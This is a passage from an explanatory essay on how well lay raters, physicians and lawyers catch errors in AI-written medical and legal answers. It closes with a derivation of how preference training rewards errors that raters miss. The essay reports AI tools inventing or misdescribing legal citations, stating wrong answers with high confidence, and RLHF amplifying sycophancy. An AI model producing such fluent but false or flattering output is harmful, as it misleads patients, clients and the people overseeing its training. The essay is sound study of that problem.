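GPT-5 found 71% of the errors that the medical adjudicators upheld and 80% of those that the fact-checkers upheld, and about 90% of the errors it reported were real by either standard. These figures overstate its performance, because its own proposals helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran the check nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the new reports to adjudicators. By medical adjudication, the median detection rate was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, still about three times the rate of an individual annotator.

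GPT-5 also missed errors that experts had caught. In MedExpert, the experts flagged 59 sections that GPT-5 did not, and adjudicators confirmed an error in 32 of them.

Without adjudication, GPT-5 would have looked far less accurate. Its precision was 2% when measured only against sections where all the annotators agreed, because the annotators had marked almost nothing as wrong. A developer with only those labels would have discarded the AI judge as a source of false alarms, even though most of its reports were right.

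### What an overall rating leaves out

In a preference comparison, raters give an overall verdict and are not asked to check each section. To see how well overall verdicts reflect errors, Cecil and Freedman compared each answer's average accuracy rating with the share of its sections that contained an error. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible rating contained at least one error. Among answers of one or two sections that were wrong in every section, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

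Part of this gap must come from errors annotators never noticed at either stage, and the rest from errors they noticed later, or noticed and forgave. The three-point scale is also crude. A preference comparison may be more sensitive when two answers contradict each other, because the contradiction shows the rater where to look, but there is no such hint when both answers recommend the same wrong dose.

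Physicians' overall ratings can also reflect qualities other than accuracy. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta's Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences sampled from each.

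When the physicians judged whole answers, they gave other physicians' answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. When they judged single sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The physicians' answers were the shortest. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters took length and elaboration as signs of correctness, and that judging one sentence at a time helped them separate the two. Doctors therefore seem to favor longer answers, as crowdworkers do, even when asked only whether an answer is correct.

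The sentence ratings could also miss errors that depend on more than one sentence, such as a dose that is wrong only for the age given in another sentence. The study had no planted mistakes, so a score of 0.98 may mean that the answers were nearly all correct or that the physicians overlooked the same faults.

### How far physicians agree with one another

Bologna and colleagues had three physicians rate each answer, and measured their agreement with Randolph's kappa:

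| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings. When physicians judged single sentences, they agreed more about correctness, perhaps because they could compare each claim with what they knew, but less about relevance, which depends on how the parts of an answer fit together. They agreed little about risks in either format. To judge whether an answer warns the patient properly, a physician has to work out what it should have contained, and physicians evidently disagree about that. Omissions are therefore hard for professionals as well as lay raters to judge.

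Most of the difference between the 0.74 for correctness and the 0.05 among Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators comes from the use of different statistics. The 0.74 is a Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every verdict is equally likely by chance. The 0.05 is a Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't make that assumption and so drops sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. The medical adjudicators agreed on 92 of the 114 sections that two of them judged, or 81%, and both found an error in 90 of those 92. With two possible verdicts, 81% agreement gives a Randolph's kappa of $(0.81 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or about 0.61. With three possible verdicts, a Randolph's kappa of 0.74 corresponds to raw agreement of about 83%.

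The rate of agreement was thus about the same in both groups of physicians, and most of it was on each group's more common verdict. Neither result shows that physicians would agree on the few wrong answers in a mostly correct set, the kind of agreement that matters for expert-level errors.

A larger set of judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how chatbots handle medical conversations. Physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria, such as asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although most cases were judged by only two physicians. Such disagreement is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75% overall and 48% in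 borderline cases.

The researchers also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement. The researchers found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged cases in their own specialty, but this test was weak because each physician's specialty had to be guessed from the cases that person had judged.

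Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Questions with no settled medical answer showed no such increase. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe but doesn't mention any other drugs. One physician may approve an answer suited to most people, while another marks it down for not asking about them. Developers could reduce this kind of disagreement by giving raters more information about the patient or telling them how to handle missing details, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

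Beliefs about where an answer came from can add to the disagreement. For example, physicians who knew that GPT-3 had written an answer rated it as less accurate.

### Doctors who review AI output as part of their work

Annotators know that their job is to judge the text, but in many hospitals doctors also see AI-written text as a draft to send or a suggestion to consider. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this by Biro and colleagues (2025), with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. The physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

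According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they were symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

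At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and on average a physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unchanged, so at least another 20% edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians described the drafts as trustworthy and 75% described them as safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because primary care physicians know how diabetic ketoacidosis presents. If Biro and colleagues are right, detection could get worse as models improve, since a reviewer who sees one bad draft in 500 has less reason to stay alert than one who sees four in 18. The simulation was small, and because every physician worked from AI drafts, it doesn't show how many of the same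 warning signs they would have missed writing from scratch.

#### A randomised trial of flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), tested whether training protects doctors against wrong suggestions from a language model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

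Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

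Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

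Everyone in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so it compared good advice with bad advice. Physicians with no AI might have scored below 84.9%, in which case part of the gap reflects help that the second group didn't get. GPT-4o's age matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

#### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A doctor who doubts a recommendation can look at its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined how physicians use such sources. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook before it answers a question about skin disease, and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged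 whether each citation supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Most of the benefit and most of the danger appeared when a physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA:

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
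|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Trusting a supportive citation was generally reasonable. CORA answered 93% of questions correctly when most physicians found a supporting citation, and 66% otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when one didn't.

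The drop from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. The wrong answers from CORA that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible, and a plausible wrong answer would persuade some physicians even without a citation. The study cannot separate CORA's contribution to the higher accuracy from the effect of thinking about the question again.

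Those 48 cases are the important ones for ratings because the physician had already chosen the correct answer in each. The physicians had the relevant knowledge or had guessed right, yet they gave up the correct answer in 17 cases. A physician comparing two chatbot answers usually hasn't written down their own answer first, so the data wouldn't show the same change of mind.

### Knowledge, time, sources and task design

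Even doctors are sometimes limited by their medical knowledge. Chanda's physicians worked in dermatology but got 29% of the questions wrong unaided, and Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators felt unable to judge without research in 12% of their initial verdicts. A general practitioner can't know all of medicine. But the draft replies about a blood clot and a child with ketoacidosis show that doctors also miss things they know well, and hiring more specialised doctors would do little to prevent those errors.

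Too little time could explain some of the misses, but not all. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues spent about four minutes on each answer of roughly 100 words. Some contractors who rated Google's Bard had three minutes per task. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, and the planted errors still misled many of them. None of these studies varied only the time, so it is unclear how much an extra ten minutes would help.

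The fact-checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study recorded a verdict before and after searching, which gives some idea of how much looking things up adds. In 35% of their initial verdicts, they could not judge without research. In about two thirds of those cases, they then found an error or a claim they could not find support for. When they had initially thought a section correct, the search changed their minds about a fifth of the time. They had also read comments pointing to the suspected error, so a rater who started with only the answer would probably find less.

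Searching the web can also mislead a fact-checker. One chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospitals' websites and treated the claim as a fabrication. The medical adjudicator judged it correct, since some patients do have such complications. Failing to find a claim online is weak evidence that it is false, and a doctor may know this when a fact-checker does not.

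Developers have the most control over task design. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took about 460 seconds per answer to rate every sampled sentence, nearly twice as long as they took to give one overall rating. Sampling three sentences per answer instead of six cut the time to about that of an overall rating, with similar reliability. For training, though, the sample may leave out the sentence with the wrong dose.

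Warnings can also direct a doctor's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both measures, the trial can't show which one helped. General advice to be careful may achieve less than a warning about a particular case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which "cognitive forcing", a technique for making people question their first diagnosis,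 failed to reduce medical students' errors.

Amoei and colleagues argue that a second checker reduces errors only insofar as the two checkers fail on different cases. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If both are in fact wrong in 1.5%, they fail together about twice as often as independent checkers would, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Doctors who defer to the model increase this overlap, so Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's.

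A rater could do the same by noting the main points of a good answer before reading the two candidates. Some of Chanda's physicians still abandoned correct answers after committing to them, so this precaution doesn't prevent deference, but it does make it visible. If a doctor writes down a weekly dose of methotrexate and then approves an answer that recommends a daily one, the developer can see the conflict and ask a second doctor to review it before the rating is used to train the reward model.

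## Can legal mistakes be detected by lay raters, or by lawyers?

Whether a landlord can evict a tenant for keeping a dog depends on the country or state, the date, the wording of the lease, and perhaps what the landlord said when the tenant moved in. The same answer can therefore be right for one tenant and wrong for another. Lay raters can't tell from the text whether it is right, and neither can a lawyer who doesn't know the local rule and doesn't look it up.

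Most of the legal research has not measured how often lay raters or lawyers catch mistakes, so those rates are harder to estimate than they were for medicine.

### How a legal answer can be wrong

A legal answer may rely on a rule from the wrong jurisdiction. Most US federal appeals courts cover a region, called a circuit, and they sometimes disagree about what the same statute means. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI research tools sold to lawyers, and one of the test questions was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. An accurate summary of another circuit's rule could be the wrong answer to this question.

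A chatbot can also be wrong because the law has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian law and measured how often they gave wrong answers with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that had since been amended. Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, so a rater could not have relied on it as a warning of errors.

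Sometimes an answer cites a real case for something the court did not decide. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, one of the tools Magesh and colleagues tested, answered that a borrower returns part of the money from a fraudulent loan when the bank takes back the house that secured it. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*, as the court's own view.

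Mistakes about deadlines can cause people to lose their rights. The Westlaw tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to claim that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot hear a late claim even if the other side doesn't object. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional. A creditor who believed the answer might give up a claim that a court could still hear. If an answer leaves out an exception to a rule, the reader has nothing to look up, as with a missing warning in medical advice.

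An answer that states the law accurately can still harm the client. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer has to know the client and the case, in addition to the law, to notice these mistakes.

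### Checking one answer

Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, wrote that if a driver can't produce identification, police may make a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described a case called *Arturo D.*, in which the court upheld such a search without a warrant, and it cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353. A checker would have to answer several questions:

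1. Does the cited case exist? CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, lets anyone enter a citation and see the case it belongs to. *Lopez* is a real decision of the California Supreme Court.
2. Did the court in *Arturo D.* uphold the search? It did.
3. Does *Lopez* support the rule? The checker has to open the decision and read it. *Lopez* discusses *Arturo D.* because it overturned it.
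4. Does *Lopez* still stand, and does it apply where the police stopped the driver? A citator, a database that records how later courts have treated a decision, helps with the first part. The second depends on a fact about the driver.

The answer passes the first two checks, so a rater who stopped there would approve it. A patient lay rater could find the mistake by reading *Lopez*, since understanding that one decision has replaced another takes no legal training. But lay raters may not know that a real, accurately described case can be worthless as authority, so they may see no reason to read on.

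Looking up the cited case does not always reveal the error. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The citation linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's own citator gave it a positive symbol, so a checker who looked up only the linked case would have found nothing wrong. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it.

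A search can also make a correct answer look wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI systems on excerpts from legal briefs, the written arguments that parties file in court. The excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup did not find. A rater who treated a failed search as proof that a citation was invented would have rejected all of them, much as a medical fact-checker rejected a true statement about Rocky Mountain spotted fever. Commercial databases have better coverage, but a lay rater is unlikely to have a subscription.

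### Lay readers' willingness to act on advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 288 lay people, using the same 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law each time. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and one from a lawyer who specialised in the subject. Each participant saw only one of the two.

In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

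| | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, participants were more willing to act on the AI's advice, by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. When they knew the source, there was no clear difference.

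The other 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, a participant would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So lay people can recognise AI advice slightly better than chance and still prefer it, although recognition and preference were tested on different people.

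These experiments measure whether participants were willing to act on the advice and could recognise its source, not whether they could detect errors in it. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was correct, so participants who favoured the AI's answer may have been right to do so on some questions.

In one of the questions, a homeowner was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply, citing sections of two planning Acts. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is a listed building or stands in a conservation area or national park. A preference comparison would have shown a rater both answers, and anyone who saw both would notice the conflict. But to choose correctly, the rater would still need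 to look up the planning rules and find out where the house was.

The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, and scored worse on a standard measure of readability, so neither length nor ease of reading explains the preference for the AI's advice. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality. In the study of GPT-3's medical answers, by contrast, participants found the AI's text easier to understand.

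The lawyers were also at a disadvantage because they rarely give advice in a single paragraph. Only three took part, one of whom co-wrote the study, so the result may partly reflect their personal styles. The participants spent about 45 seconds on each item and were not instructed to look for mistakes. Google's contractors, who judged answers on state laws among other subjects, did have that instruction.

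### Legal experts as graders

Magesh and colleagues had people with legal expertise grade answers from AI tools. They tested Lexis+ AI, two tools from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 on 202 questions. They copied 40 of these from an existing legal test set and bar exam preparation material, and wrote or adapted the rest. The three legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database and give the language model the documents they find. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and unsourced correct answers as incomplete.

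| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

The Westlaw tool produced the longest answers, which left more room for errors and gave the graders more to check. Magesh and colleagues call the grading expensive and time-consuming because each claim and citation has to be checked separately. They also chose not to let AI tools check their own answers.

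To test whether the grading was consistent, a fourth grader judged 48 answers using only the written instructions, without seeing the earlier grades. The fourth grader agreed with the original verdict on 41 (85%), for a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for a difficult task, but even experts with detailed definitions sometimes disagreed. The agreement rate does not measure how many mistakes the graders caught, because a mistake that both missed would count as agreement. Unlike ordinary raters, the graders also knew where to look, because many questions had known answers and some deliberately contained a false premise or concerned an overturned case.

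The percentages describe products from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises reading them with caution for this reason, but also describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with a newer Westlaw tool. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a separate trial in which experienced public defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations and missed legal nuances, but that figure also counts answers that were merely wordy or incomplete.

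#### Older evidence on agreement

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme for testing search technology, ran a Legal Track from 2006 to 2011. Trained assessors, many of them law students or lawyers, judged whether documents were relevant to requests like those one side in a lawsuit sends the other. Two assessors who judged the same document often disagreed. In later years, a senior lawyer ruled on contested judgements and overturned many of them, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. Relevance is a vaguer question than whether a case supports a claim, so agreement about legal errors could well be higher.

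### Lawyers and students working with AI text

Among studies from 2025 and 2026 of people with legal training using or judging AI-written text, one described by the website devtake comes closest to a preference comparison by domain experts. Law professors compared answers to 40 questions about contract law without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's 75% of the time. But the professors had no answer key and were choosing the response they would rather a student received, so clarity and tone counted alongside accuracy. Some questions asked for a specific case or section of a code, and counting the errors in those answers would show how often the professors had preferred a wrong one.

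Even experts can miss legal errors on a first reading. A Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), tested language models on the qualifying exam for a tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. The judgments they wrote looked formally correct and well phrased, and the expert jury at first thought them legally valid. On closer examination, the jury found citations to statutes that do not exist and real provisions applied to irrelevant points. Because it was marking an exam, the jury had a reason to read closely that a rater with a queue of tasks may not have.

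Practising lawyers describe the same difficulty. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than plainly wrong citations. One gave the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may give a plausible account of how the state's courts are divided and cite a case, but misstate what the case says. This lawyer caught such errors by reading the cases, but interviews can't measure how many errors lawyers miss when they don't read them.

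Encountering false citations may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 Indian law students, who rated how thoroughly they verified AI output. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But the students were rating their own habits, and careful checking could instead be the cause, since people who check more citations will find more false ones.

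In a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group had it from the outset and the other only as a final editor. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. However, according to TaxProf Blog, bringing AI in early tended to improve weak first drafts and make excellent ones worse. Perhaps the stronger students accepted text worse than they would have written themselves. Marks for finished work can't show whether these students overlooked the faults or saw them and ran out of time to fix them.

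Lawyers also have to compare AI texts in their ordinary work. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes choosing between two summaries of a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial. In the paper's example, a summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The transcript supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance. A lawyer could catch this only by checking the testimony, and the nine transcripts in the study averaged about 3,760 lines each.

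### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers keep citing invented cases in court filings, even though these should be the easiest legal errors to catch, because anyone with access to a good database can search for them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

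In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers stood by the decisions when the court and the opposing side questioned them, and submitted purported copies that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes a Guardian report, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a made-up case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

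Lawyers who are warned of an error don't always check their work properly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer learned that his filing cited real cases but contained quotations that did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. To correct it, he would have had to read the decisions. Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he probably knew the risk.

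Carelessness with citations also predates AI. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker over excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and found more than ten citation typos that the writers had missed. A wrong page number is usually harmless, but the researchers expected high-quality citations in these briefs because they came from federal appeals courts.

#### What the count can't show

A researcher couldn't calculate an error rate from the database without also knowing how many AI-assisted filings lawyers had checked and how many false citations they had removed before filing. The entries also mix two kinds of failure. Some lawyers may have read a false citation and found it convincing, but others never checked. In several cases that Liu and colleagues cite, lawyers blamed a lack of time.

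The count probably also overrepresents obvious errors. An opponent who can't find a cited case will tell the judge, but a slightly wrong description of a real case may go unnoticed. Court filings have an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes, while a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction has no one in that role.

Changes in the count are hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 690 in mid-December 2025. It has more than tripled in less than a year, although some of the growth may come from better tracking. Yet the quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin, who thinks there are not many cases, all things considered, attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. In earlier tests by Liu and colleagues,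 the share of invented citations rose from 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, so any improvement would have to come from later models or from tools that look cases up. If Charlotin is right, we can infer little from the decline about whether lawyers have become better at checking.

### The missing experiment

The legal evidence is weaker than the clinical evidence. Researchers have planted mistakes in medical texts and counted how many of them doctors found, and Denecke and Gabarron did something similar with lay people. None of the legal studies here provides a detection rate for lawyers or lay people, so they can't show whether lawyers catch more or fewer mistakes than doctors do. The studies do show that fluent legal text can mislead experts at first, and that lawyers sometimes skip checks they know how to make.

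Legal mistakes could be easier to detect than medical ones, because a written decision can often settle a legal point for anyone who reads it carefully, while a medical answer may depend on judgements that physicians disagree about. But they could also be harder to detect, because few lawyers can remember the current rule in every jurisdiction, whereas a doctor can recognise a dangerous dose from memory.

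Researchers could test this by giving lay people and lawyers the same AI answers to ordinary legal questions. Most answers would be sound, but some would contain a planted mistake, such as citing a repealed rule or omitting an exception. Participants would first choose between two answers, as raters do, and then mark any errors. Randomly varying how much time participants had and whether they could use a legal database would show whether they missed mistakes because they lacked knowledge or because they didn't check. Some of the lawyers would need to practise in the relevant jurisdiction and others elsewhere, because a training project may not be able to find the right specialist for every question.

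Liu and colleagues have built a set of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of them with altered citations, quotations or descriptions of cases. They used it to test AI checkers, but it could also be used to test lawyers and lay people. The excerpts cover only mistakes that involve a citation. To test for other mistakes, such as a missed deadline in advice to a tenant, someone would have to write new answers, and a lawyer who knows the local rules would have to confirm which ones were wrong.

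## What does training do with the mistakes that raters miss?

If enough raters overlook a mistake, and the answer containing it reads better than the alternative, training makes the mistake more likely. A little algebra shows how many raters are enough. Suppose two answers tell a patient with rheumatoid arthritis how to take methotrexate. Answer A is clear and friendly but recommends a daily dose, which can kill. Answer B is clumsier and gives the correct weekly dose. A share $d$ of raters notice the error and choose B. The others judge the answers on everything else, and choose A with probability $s$. The share of comparisons that A wins is then

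$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = (1-d)\,s$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, whichever answer wins more than half of the comparisons gets the higher score. The reward model therefore favours the dangerous answer whenever

$$d < 1 - \frac{1}{2s}$$

If $s$ is 0.7, the threshold is about 29%. When only 20% of raters notice the daily dose, A wins 56% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24, in A's favour. All the numbers in this derivation are illustrative.

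Training magnifies even a gap as small as 0.24. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the exact solution of the training objective gives A 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and 92% of the time when β is 0.1. At the lower β, the trained model gives the correct dose only 8% of the time, even though the raters were close to evenly split.

The threshold depends on how much better A reads. If 60% of the raters who miss the error prefer A, the reward favours B once about 17% of all raters detect the error. If 90% of them prefer A, the threshold rises to 44%. If the two answers read equally well, $s$ is 0.5 and the threshold is zero, so even a few raters who notice the error will tip the reward towards B. Training therefore rewards mistakes only when they come with attractive text, and an assertive tone or extra length can make text attractive.

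The formula also assumes that everyone who notices the error votes against A. Some raters may notice it and still choose A, for example because they think the patient will read the label on the packet anyway. If a fifth of those who notice do this, the threshold rises from 29% to 40%.

### Random slips and shared blind spots

Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, do much less damage. Let $p$ be the share of votes that B would get if nobody slipped, and suppose each vote has a probability $e$ of being reversed. B's share becomes $p'$, where

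$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the right-hand side keeps its sign, so random mislabelling shrinks the reward gap but can't reverse it. If 80% of raters would choose B, the gap is 1.39. If random errors then reverse 40% of the votes, B still wins 56% of the comparisons and leads by 0.24, the same lead the dangerous answer had when 80% of raters overlooked the error.

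Extra votes also reduce the effect of random slips but amplify a shared blind spot. With random slips, a majority of five raters chooses B, the correct answer, in 61% of cases instead of 56%, so its lead grows. With the shared blind spot, each rater has a 56% chance of choosing A, the daily dose, so a majority of five chooses it 61% of the time and a majority of 101 about 89% of the time. A project that paid for five votes per pair to improve its data would nearly double the reward for the dangerous answer, from 0.24 to 0.45.

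Adding expert raters helps if they catch errors that the others miss. Suppose experts detect 60% of such errors and lay raters 20%, and that raters in both groups choose A with probability 0.7 when they miss the error. The average detection rate reaches the 29% threshold when experts supply about 21% of the labels, and the two doses then receive equal reward. Above that share, B receives the higher reward. The difference is 0.32 when experts supply half of the labels and 0.94 when they supply all of them.

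This calculation depends heavily on the 60% figure. In Cecil and Freedman's study of long chatbot answers, individual annotators found about 21% of the errors. If experts did no better than that, the reward would still favour A even if they supplied every label.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this argument. They write about answers that endorse a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any fault that an answer either has or lacks. They pair each faulty answer a model might give to a prompt with each sound one. The reward model scores the faulty answers higher on average exactly when the log-odds of the faulty answer winning, averaged over those pairs, is positive. If the policy then moves only slightly towards higher scores, the sign of this average also determines whether the fault becomes more or less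 common.

Averaging log-odds instead of votes can change which answer the reward favours. In nine of ten hypothetical pairs, the daily dose is in the middle of a long paragraph and A wins 56% of the time. In the tenth, it is in the first line and A wins only 5% of the time. A still wins slightly more than half of all the votes, but the average log-odds is −0.08, so the reward favours the weekly dose. A few comparisons in which the error is obvious can outweigh many in which it is hidden, provided that the reward model treats them as instances of the same fault. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit people's preferences exactly, and neither assumption holds for real reward models.

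### Over-optimisation

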